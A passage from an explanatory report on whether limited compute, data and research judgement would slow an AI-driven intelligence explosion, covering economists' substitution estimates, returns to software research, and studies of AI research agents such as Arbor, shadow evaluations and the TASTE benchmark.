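| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

The three versions differ hugely at the bottom of the table and hardly at all at the top. A developer whose researchers do ten times as much thinking would make progress 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast, depending on the version. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to see that difference. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of how fast the efficiency of AI software as a whole improves, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the second pace is 1.8 times the first, a wider gap than the one between 2.4 and 3.2. The speed-ups that developers now report are therefore almost no help in working out where the limit lies, or whether there is one. The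 versions would differ clearly only with something like the 20 million artificial researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate, which for a company with 2,000 human researchers corresponds to the table's row for 10,000 times as much thinking.

The limit also depends on *a*, which gets far less attention than ρ. If a developer spends its money sensibly, *a* equals the share of its research budget that goes to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would put *a* closer to two thirds than to a half. Raising *a* from a half to two thirds lowers the limit from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2 and from 5.7 to 2.8 for ρ = −0.4. At ρ = 0, where there is no limit, a thousand times as much thinking would speed up research tenfold instead of 32-fold.

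These limits assume that research compute stays constant. Doubling both thinking and research compute doubles the pace of research, so a developer with abundant thinking would speed up roughly in proportion to its research compute. If ρ = −0.2, a = 0.5, and thinking has already grown a thousandfold, doubling thinking again would increase the pace by 14%, while doubling research compute would increase it by 73%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer's research compute grew at that rate, a limit of 5.7 would rise to about 19 within a year.

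### A tight limit or a loose one

The research institute Epoch AI argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* for a tight limit on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. It started from an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7 (ρ of about −0.43). If AI research were similar, Epoch AI expects that such an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

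The formula limits the pace of research but not its total progress, so it does not give that result by itself. Research at 5.7 times today's pace would still get almost six years' work done in one. The result also depends on ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency doubles the effort needed to keep up the same rate of growth. A pace 5.7 times today's would then fall back to today's once efficiency had risen 5.7-fold, which is less than tenfold. Estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find vary widely.

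Epoch AI also found that, among the areas of software it has studied, AI had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest improvement in software, each about three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, though it doesn't show how much a shortage of them would slow progress. Like Jones, Epoch AI points out that researchers have already automated much of their own work without any dramatic speed-up. It acknowledges that all this evidence is weak and does not rule out an elasticity of one or more in AI research.

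Tom Davidson argues for a loose limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives limits between roughly 2 and 100. He expects ρ in AI research to lie between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons, some stronger than others.

Davidson's best argument is that researchers need computing power only to run experiments. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. An AI system that improves algorithms would then increase both research labour and the number of experiments, so the limit that comes from a fixed amount of computing power would not apply. A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that these need more computing power as the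 largest models grow. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. Yet algorithmic progress, he says, has not slowed.

Josephson thinks that this overlooks how much the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small next to a frontier run but huge by the standards of a few years ago, and may be large enough to reveal improvements that only appear at scale. The number of researchers has also grown quickly, which could have made up for fewer large runs if researchers can partly substitute for them. The record is therefore evidence against a strict need for near-frontier experiments, but not against a moderate one.

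Davidson also points out that estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because businesses need years to reorganise around a changed mix of inputs. He suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. That may be true of software and schedules, but a new way of doing research also needs testing, which uses compute.

He also points out that the estimates are based on adding workers, not on making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. If that were right, it would be evidence about the value of talent more than about computing power, and eight guesses are weak evidence. One of the arguments he ranks highest is that the economists' figures imply implausibly low limits. He finds it hard to believe that trillions of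 superintelligent researchers could not speed up AI progress even tenfold, when they could shrink experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. This argument is based on his judgement and that of the researchers he has talked to.

Finally, Davidson thinks a developer needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments, such as better extrapolation from small runs or better software around an existing model. The formula assumes that the scarcest input limits the pace of research, but he expects a developer to switch to whichever route makes best use of abundant thinking.

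He nevertheless takes the bottleneck seriously. He puts the chance that AI software improves 100,000-fold within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40%. Within his range for ρ, limited computing power would barely matter at first but could slow progress sharply later, as in the table.

### Does the formula hold that far?

Estimates of ρ usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Predicting an intelligence explosion requires extrapolating them to cases where the ratio changes by factors of thousands or more. Economists use the formula because its properties are convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range.

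The formula gives extreme results when computing power changes a lot. It treats researchers and computing power alike, so if the number of researchers stayed fixed, unlimited chips could speed up research only 5.7-fold at ρ = −0.4. Anyone who uses the formula to show that computing power limits progress therefore has to accept that researchers limit it just as strictly. Under the formula, a developer with today's staff and a thousandth of today's chips would work at 0.5% of today's pace if ρ were −0.4, at 1% if it were −0.2 and at 3% if it were 0. Computing power that grows 3.3-fold a year increases a thousandfold in about six years, but the record of recent AI research is a poor test of these predictions. Research was also easier six years ago because fewer of the good ideas had been found, and nobody can cleanly separate that effect from the effect of having fewer chips.

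The formula must be wrong in the extreme, because an unlimited number of AI systems could work through the arithmetic of a training run in their heads, replacing the chips entirely with thinking. Davidson brings this up as a toy example, since it would waste an absurd amount of computing power. The example shows only that no hard limit can hold all the way to infinity. The limit might still hold over every range that a developer could reach.

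### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of researchers and chips for the work they want done. If chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company will shift strongly towards chips if the two are good substitutes, but hardly at all if it needs them in fixed proportions. The elasticity σ is the percentage change in the ratio of chips to researchers for each 1% change in their relative price.

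They estimated σ in two ways. When K is total research compute, the estimate is 2.58, so thinking easily replaces computing power. When K is the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest model, the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more frontier experiments.

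An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose that computing power becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold fall in price has raised the ratio of computing power to researchers a hundredfold, so σ = log 100 / log 10 = 2. Now suppose that the largest model also needs 100 times as much computing power as before. Each frontier experiment then costs ten times as much, and the company can run the same number of them per researcher as before. The price of an experiment has risen tenfold without changing the ratio of experiments to researchers, so σ = 0.

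The two estimates therefore differ in whether they assume that researchers can learn from small experiments or need ones that grow with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu have to choose one of these assumptions before they estimate anything, so their data cannot settle which is right. They allow for extrapolation by a factor x. If tests at a thousandth of frontier size were fully informative, x would be 1,000 and the company could run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant x does not affect their estimate of σ. If AI systems got steadily better at extrapolating, x would rise, and computing power would constrain research less than the second estimate implies.

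The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used a report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost a third as much as its training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a split of 90% for experiments and 10% for final runs, which implies a ratio 27 times as high, although the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. The method absorbs a constant error in the ratio, but a ratio that changed over time would distort the results. The estimate for frontier experiments would be affected most, because a fixed ratio means that the number of such experiments per company never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this.

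Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways, with mostly similar results. For DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, the two estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below one. That makes thinking and computing power weak complements, with a limit of roughly 300 times today's pace at a = 0.5. The finding that thinking and computing power easily replace each other is therefore less robust than the strong complementarity in the other model, which itself depends on the fixed ratio. Whitfill and Wu are now among the co-authors of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

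### Experiments on research itself

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a trial would work inside an AI company. Managers would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. This would avoid most problems with the historical data, because chance would decide which teams got more chips. But the company would have to give scarce researchers and chips to teams that might not use them best.

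They suggest two cheaper versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

The survey would reveal much less about the limit than the trial with AI labour. With twice the thinking and the same chips, the formula gives 1.38 times the progress at ρ = −0.4 and 1.41 times at ρ = 0, and no manager can guess accurately enough to tell these apart. The survey answers would mainly help to estimate a, the weight of computing power at the present mix. To estimate ρ, the company has to change the mix a lot. With a hundred times as much thinking, progress would be 3.9 times as fast at ρ = −0.4, 6.0 times at ρ = −0.2 and ten times at ρ = 0, differences that a trial could plausibly detect. A company can increase a team's labour that much with AI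 agents, though not with people. Human researchers and AI agents may not be interchangeable, so the result would apply to the kind of agents in the trial.

A trial would also have to last long enough to show whether improvements from small experiments carry over to large models. A team with few chips might look productive for a month by finding many gains at small scale, then lose most of them in the next full-size run. Only companies with frontier-scale computing power can check whether the gains carry over.

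Until such results exist, anyone modeling an intelligence explosion has to assume an answer or leave the question out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI thinking replaces human thinking, and leaves a full account of computing power to later work. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. They think the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

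### Data from the real world

Some researchers expect data to run short before computing power does. Data also matters to the dispute about algorithms, because better data may explain much of what looks like better software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from improvements in data quality.

The strongest claim is in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), where the policy researcher Tom Reed argues that AI systems get good at the tasks they can practise, and that AI companies have no data for practising most tasks. Programming is an exception because its written record consists of the programs themselves. For most other work, the record consists of descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He doubts that more efficient learning would help,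 because no learner can extract information from data that don't exist.

Reed also doubts that AI companies could simulate the missing practice. They would need a reliable way to measure success, and their automatic measures already fail to match how well systems work in real use. He reports that the people who maintain the software used in a well-known programming test would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accept. For anything that depends on what customers or voters want, he thinks the relevant facts don't exist until people respond to an actual product. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. He expects an isolated AI developer to produce systems that look more and more intelligent on its own tests but disappoint outside them.

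Davidson gives the opposite view in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than self-driving cars have needed, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. If an AI system could master many digital skills quickly, it would probably have found a general way of learning, and might need only a small amount of real-world data to adapt it. He expects companies to pay for whatever data they lack. According to Transformer, they already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on computing power, and some people guess that they also use 20% of their computing power to generate data.

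The comparison with the teenager is weaker than it sounds, because a teenager who can drive after 20 hours has already spent 16 or more years seeing, moving and watching other people drive. The money argument has limits too. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds practice environments for AI models, told Transformer that expert knowledge is the bottleneck. To build tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions, for instance, his company needs people who are very good at attacking models, and there are few to hire.

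Reed also expects a shortage of data to slow AI research, because running a huge computing cluster or coordinating dozens of projects depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the work, it would take months to collect enough recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. This argument is convincing for chip factories but less so for software improvements, where a system can change a training recipe, run it and observe the loss. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress, but they note that AI systems in mathematics and programming now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. In those fields a developer can use computing power to produce data, so a shortage of data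 becomes a shortage of computing power. They think progress in biology may depend more on real-world feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive.

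## How AI agents choose and test research ideas

An AI developer with limited computing power has to choose which ideas to test, and AI agents now make some of those choices. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor and a computer to run programs on, to work through a long task largely by itself. Agents search well when a program can score every attempt within hours, but they do much worse when someone first has to decide what would count as good evidence.

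### Searching with a score

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, a research system from Renmin University of China and Microsoft Research. Arbor starts with something that already works, such as a program for training a small language model, and a score to improve. It records its search as a tree, with broad directions near the root and specific changes to the program further out. Each entry holds a hypothesis, the version of the program that implements it, the score and a short lesson.

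One long-running agent, the coordinator, manages the tree and repeats a cycle of six steps:

1. It rereads the tree, including the lessons so far and the directions it has given up.
2. It picks a direction and adds a few new hypotheses under it.
3. It decides which of the untested hypotheses to try next.
4. It hands each of these to a separate worker agent, which makes the change in its own copy of the program and measures the score on a set of development examples. Several workers can run at once. A worker may fix its own bugs but may not alter the hypothesis, because the score would then be evidence about something else.
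5. It records the results and rewrites the lessons for every direction above them in the tree.
6. It measures the best new version on separate test examples and merges the change only if it beats the current best version there. Later workers then start from the improved program. The coordinator also prunes any branches that the results contradict.

One run began with a simple program that answers difficult questions by searching the web. The first hypothesis was that the program settled on answers that fit the obvious clues but missed the finer ones. Stricter checking raised the score, which supported this hypothesis. Further tests showed that a checker can reject a wrong answer but cannot supply a right one that the search never found, so the coordinator turned to gathering more evidence. In the final design, several independent searches collect evidence, and the program picks the answer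 whose evidence covers most of the conditions in the question. Accuracy on 300 test questions rose from 45% to 68%.

Jin and colleagues compared Arbor with two programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on six tasks, with 48 hours per task for each system. The table shows the scores on the test examples, and the last two columns show how many hypotheses were in Arbor's tree and how many it merged.

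| Task | Starting version | Codex | Claude Code | Arbor | Hypotheses | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer: training steps needed (fewer is better) | 3,325 | 3,325 | 3,287.5 | 3,237.5 | 26 | 2 |
| Model design: loss (lower is better) | 1.098 | 1.083 | 1.033 | 1.028 | 150 | 9 |
| Command-line tasks solved | 69.8% | 73.6% | 71.7% | 77.4% | 17 | 3 |
| Web questions answered | 45.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 67.7% | 26 | 3 |
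| Writing search questions (points) | 5.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 15 | 4 |
| Writing maths problems (points) | 1.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 20.8 | 15 | 4 |

In the last two tasks, a program earns points by writing problems that a strong model tends to miss on one try but solve within four.

Arbor's trees contained 249 hypotheses. Of these, 61 beat the starting version on the development examples, and 25, or about one in ten, ended up in the final programs. The number of hypotheses only roughly matches the number of experiments, because some hypotheses are broad directions that no worker tested, and workers sometimes reran a test after fixing a bug.

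Merged changes build on one another, so the nine in the model-design task form a chain, with about 17 hypotheses per link. If every link had 17 options, there would be 17⁹, or more than 100 billion, possible chains. Arbor needed only 150 hypotheses, so this real research task fits the b × d pattern (options per link times number of links).

Some of the gains in the table are less certain than others. The test set had only 53 command-line tasks, so Arbor's 7.5-point gain amounts to four tasks and could be luck. The same test examples were also used to decide which changes to merge and to calculate the final score, which favours Arbor a little. Neither problem could explain a 22-point gain on 300 web questions.

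The lessons mattered more than the tree. Arbor won a medal in 82% of the competitions in a data-science benchmark. That fell to 64% when it kept its hypotheses in a flat list instead of a tree, and to 55% when it kept the tree but didn't pass lessons up to the broader directions. In the toy model's terms, the lessons reduce the number of rivals at the next link.

Arbor does less well when a task needs a new way of looking at the problem. In the model-design task, it correctly concluded that changing one setting at a time no longer produced useful gains and that it needed a bigger idea, but nothing in the tree supplied one. People had also chosen the starting program, the score and the kinds of change Arbor could make.

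### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that have no score to improve. In what the group, led from Princeton University, calls a shadow evaluation, researchers who had written two unpublished papers supplied the main research question of each. An agent then tried to answer the question and write a paper, which the researchers graded as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer because nobody had published it.

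One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well a developer can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data that have drifted away from what it was designed for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit and a separate allowance of chips. The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the drift paper a 1.

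The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and carried out hundreds of tests without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck. Both sets of authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when they had to decide what the results meant. The agent working on personas planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours, a quick test of one method gave some positive results, and the agent dropped the other two. The agent working on drift tried six approaches, mostly on data that it had altered artificially, and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the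 paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

A weak experiment can reject a correct idea as well as pass a wrong one. Suppose that a test on a small dataset detects a real effect only 30% of the time. An agent that tries each idea once will throw away 70% of its good ideas, while one that runs three independent tests and keeps anything that passes at least once will lose only 34%. The agent working on personas finished with almost two thirds of its model credit unspent, and the one working on drift with about 60%, so both could easily have afforded the extra tests. Both also started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so their hasty rejections removed the most interesting ideas and left the weakest. The tests were too weak to rule out the discarded ideas, but nobody has shown that those ideas were right.

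Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. Either could have given the question to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the failed attempts, and both routinely used such copies for other jobs. The AI reviewer they used on their drafts never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside reviewing tool rated their early drafts more favorably, they gave its reviews too much weight.

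Kirgis and colleagues think AI systems may already judge research better than they can do it, but they cannot confirm this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. Such a reviewer has a false-pass rate of zero but is useless, since it would also reject the right answer.

The group repeated the drift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, running in Codex. The agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left when it tested one at a larger scale. It found a dataset with real drift, which the earlier agent had hardly used, but the result was again a rejected idea and a weak paper.

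Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Both models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Still, the two models made similar mistakes in different software, so a single badly built system probably didn't cause them.

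### Judging ideas before testing them

An agent that could recognise good ideas in advance would need few tests. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures this ability for AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

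Other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred choice in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60%. The other models scored from about 41% upwards, and none did clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so their ranking means little, but all of them scored well below the researchers.

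The human figure of 77% is less impressive than it looks. It applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the difference seemed clear. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

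Part of the models' shortfall comes from habits that a developer might be able to correct. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, some models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Its overall score also rose with more thinking, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest.

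To convert these percentages into numbers of tests, suppose a link has ten rival hypotheses and a researcher tests them one at a time, starting with the most promising. If the researcher ranks the true hypothesis above any given false one with probability p, finding it takes 1 + 9 × (1 − p) tests on average. That is 5.5 tests with pure guessing, 4.6 with judgement at Fable 5's level, and 3.1 with judgement at the researchers' level. Over six links, the totals are about 33, 28 and 18 tests. Compared with guessing, the best model's judgement would save roughly one test in six, and the researchers' judgement would save almost half.

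An internal check is harder to get right, because it must permanently discard false hypotheses without discarding the true one. Its false-pass rate can be estimated by assuming that scores for true and false hypotheses follow bell curves of the same width, with true hypotheses scoring somewhat higher on average.

| Chance of ranking a true idea above a false one | False-pass rate if the check keeps 95% of true ideas | False-pass rate if it keeps only half of them |
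|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 77% | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Neither level of judgement gets below 0.1, the threshold for ten rivals at each link, even if we accept losing half the true ideas. If these figures are even roughly right for research in general, both experts and models depend on experiments at almost every link of a long chain, and judgement mostly helps them decide which experiment to run next.

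TASTE's results may not hold for research in general. Its proposals are all about AI safety, where much of the work concerns risks from future systems and nobody can yet check who was right. The labels record which plan experienced people liked, and a plan they liked can still rest on a false hypothesis. An idea for making training cheaper is much easier to assess, because a researcher can compare it with a large record of published results and then try it on a small model. The false-pass rate for such ideas may be far lower, but TASTE doesn't measure it.

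Research judgement has been difficult to measure in other fields. The post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes an earlier benchmark that counted an idea as good if the paper about it gathered citations quickly. The benchmark's creators consider this measure flawed. A commenter suggested using outcomes instead. One could take a model whose training ended just after researchers published a defence against attacks on AI systems, ask it how to break the defence, and compare its proposal with the attack that later worked. This would test whether a model can pick ideas that succeed, the ability that reduces the number of experiments needed.

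### Agents at work in a large laboratory

At the companies that build the most capable models, agents mostly work on pieces of projects that people have planned. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, the share of such pieces its agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026), OpenAI cautions that part of the increase may come from researchers delegating different tasks.

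The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work, and is much higher for monitoring experiments than for setting them up. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 58% success rate on analysis tasks. Building the environments in which developers train and evaluate models had one of the lowest rates, at 29%, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

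A success rate of 46% is too low for long projects without supervision. If a project consists of six such tasks and any failure ruins it, an agent has about a 1% chance of completing all six. At 79% the chance is still only 24%. With a reliable check after each task, the agent can retry the tasks it fails. At the 46% rate, it would then need about 13 attempts on average to complete all six, provided that each new attempt has the same chance of success. So the value of a half-reliable agent depends mainly on how easily someone can spot its failures. Researchers at OpenAI complain that work that looks finished often contains mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

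Agents also play little part in choosing research ideas. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity between January and August 2026 by stage of research and found that their use had grown in implementation and experiments but remained rare in high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

### What agents are short of

Agents readily produce plausible ideas, and in the shadow evaluations their opening hypotheses resembled those of specialists. They less often produce ideas that change the course of a project. OpenAI asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. The researchers credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in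 conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

Agents with poor judgement can still make progress when a program can score each attempt quickly and reliably, because bad ideas only lead to extra runs. Arbor rejected about nine hypotheses for each one it merged and still improved all six programs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents found training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery, all measurable with public benchmarks. The methods also had to leave the models' general abilities largely intact. The same kinds of agents fail on open-ended questions, so the scoring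 probably made the difference.

Tests are the scarce resource in this kind of work. There is a hint of this in a survey that asked 101 OpenAI researchers what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, but their willingness to give up a larger share of staff suggests that they find computing power harder to do without.

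Agents doing open-ended research are short of judgement. Those that leave more than half their budget unspent would not have done better with a larger one. They needed to know when a test was too weak to settle anything, when to start again, and when a result was worth scaling up. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by some of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, predicts that agents will bring quick progress on measurable goals such as efficiency, but not an intelligence explosion. It is unclear how far measurable goals can carry AI development. If Davidson is right that efficiency gains free up chips for more experiments, those gains will feed back into research even if agents never learn to judge open-ended questions well.

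Weak judgement is also a less permanent limit than slow experiments, because new software can improve judgement. An OpenAI researcher said he believed he was still better than the models at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

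## What experiment time does to the loop of self-improvement

Judgement and experiments both matter because they are parts of the loop of recursive self-improvement. Loops like this are common in technology. For example, engineers have long used computers to design better chips. An intelligence explosion requires a stronger loop, in which each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner.

### When each improvement pays for the next

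Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, because the easy ideas are gone, then two researchers need three months for the six papers and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

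If the number of papers rises more gently, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into eight months.

The two cases differ in the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

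When r = 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, doublings get shorter and progress accelerates, and when r is below 1, they get longer and progress slows. This assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else is scarce.

Progress that slows over time can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson start with a doubling time of one month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so all five doublings give a roughly 30-fold gain in less than a year. At r = 3, progress speeds up, and the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

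### When experiments are half of the work

Suppose that thinking and experiments have equal weight in research effort, combined by the Cobb-Douglas formula. If research compute stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effort by only √2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. If thinking has a weight of one third, the threshold is 3.

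Davidson replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which would lower the threshold again. If each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of researchers and the number of experiments, research effort also doubles, and the threshold returns to 1. The elasticity of substitution no longer matters, because both inputs grow at the same rate.

But if the useful experiments are close in size to the largest run a developer's chips allow, their number doesn't rise and the threshold stays at 2. If the number of useful experiments grows with the square root of efficiency, the threshold is about 1.3.

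The worst case for an intelligence explosion is that the number of experiments is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is below one. Extra thinking then adds less and less, and progress cannot keep accelerating forever, whatever the value of r.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of researchers grew. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI, which studied several kinds of software.

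| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the practice required | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of the five. Its range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so even there the data do not show whether r is above or below the threshold.

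Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgement. They think r could be up to twice as high if it included improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, and perhaps twice as high again if it included new abilities. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They cut it to about 0.5 to 2 for a developer with fixed hardware, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, and each new scale of computing also let them try easy ideas that had been out of reach before.

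The lower range is already discounted for scarce experiments, so the right threshold for it is 1. Using 2 would count the scarcity twice. The right threshold for the higher range is somewhere between 1 and 2. In both cases the threshold falls inside the range, and the adjustments that produced the range are as large as the differences between the measured fields.

A newer estimate puts r at 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI bases this on estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading developers grows about 2.4-fold. He adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to keep them from becoming a bottleneck. Recent progress probably meets it. Both conditions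 hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which software efficiency improves.

Tadepalli counts only staff as research input. If computing power makes up half of research effort and grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips did, total input grew about 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. With this rough correction, the same efficiency data give an r of about 0.9.

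Cunningham and colleagues assume r is 1 and estimate how much research productivity currently rises as AI improves. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. In their data, raising the index by one point takes about 15% more software efficiency, so the loop can sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of their own speed, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Self-reports are weak evidence, but they suggest the loop may be close to the threshold.

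A loop can also cross the threshold and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect one if AI is much better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's computation to zero, training as a whole would become only twice as efficient. Estimates of r from past data can't reveal such a limit in advance.

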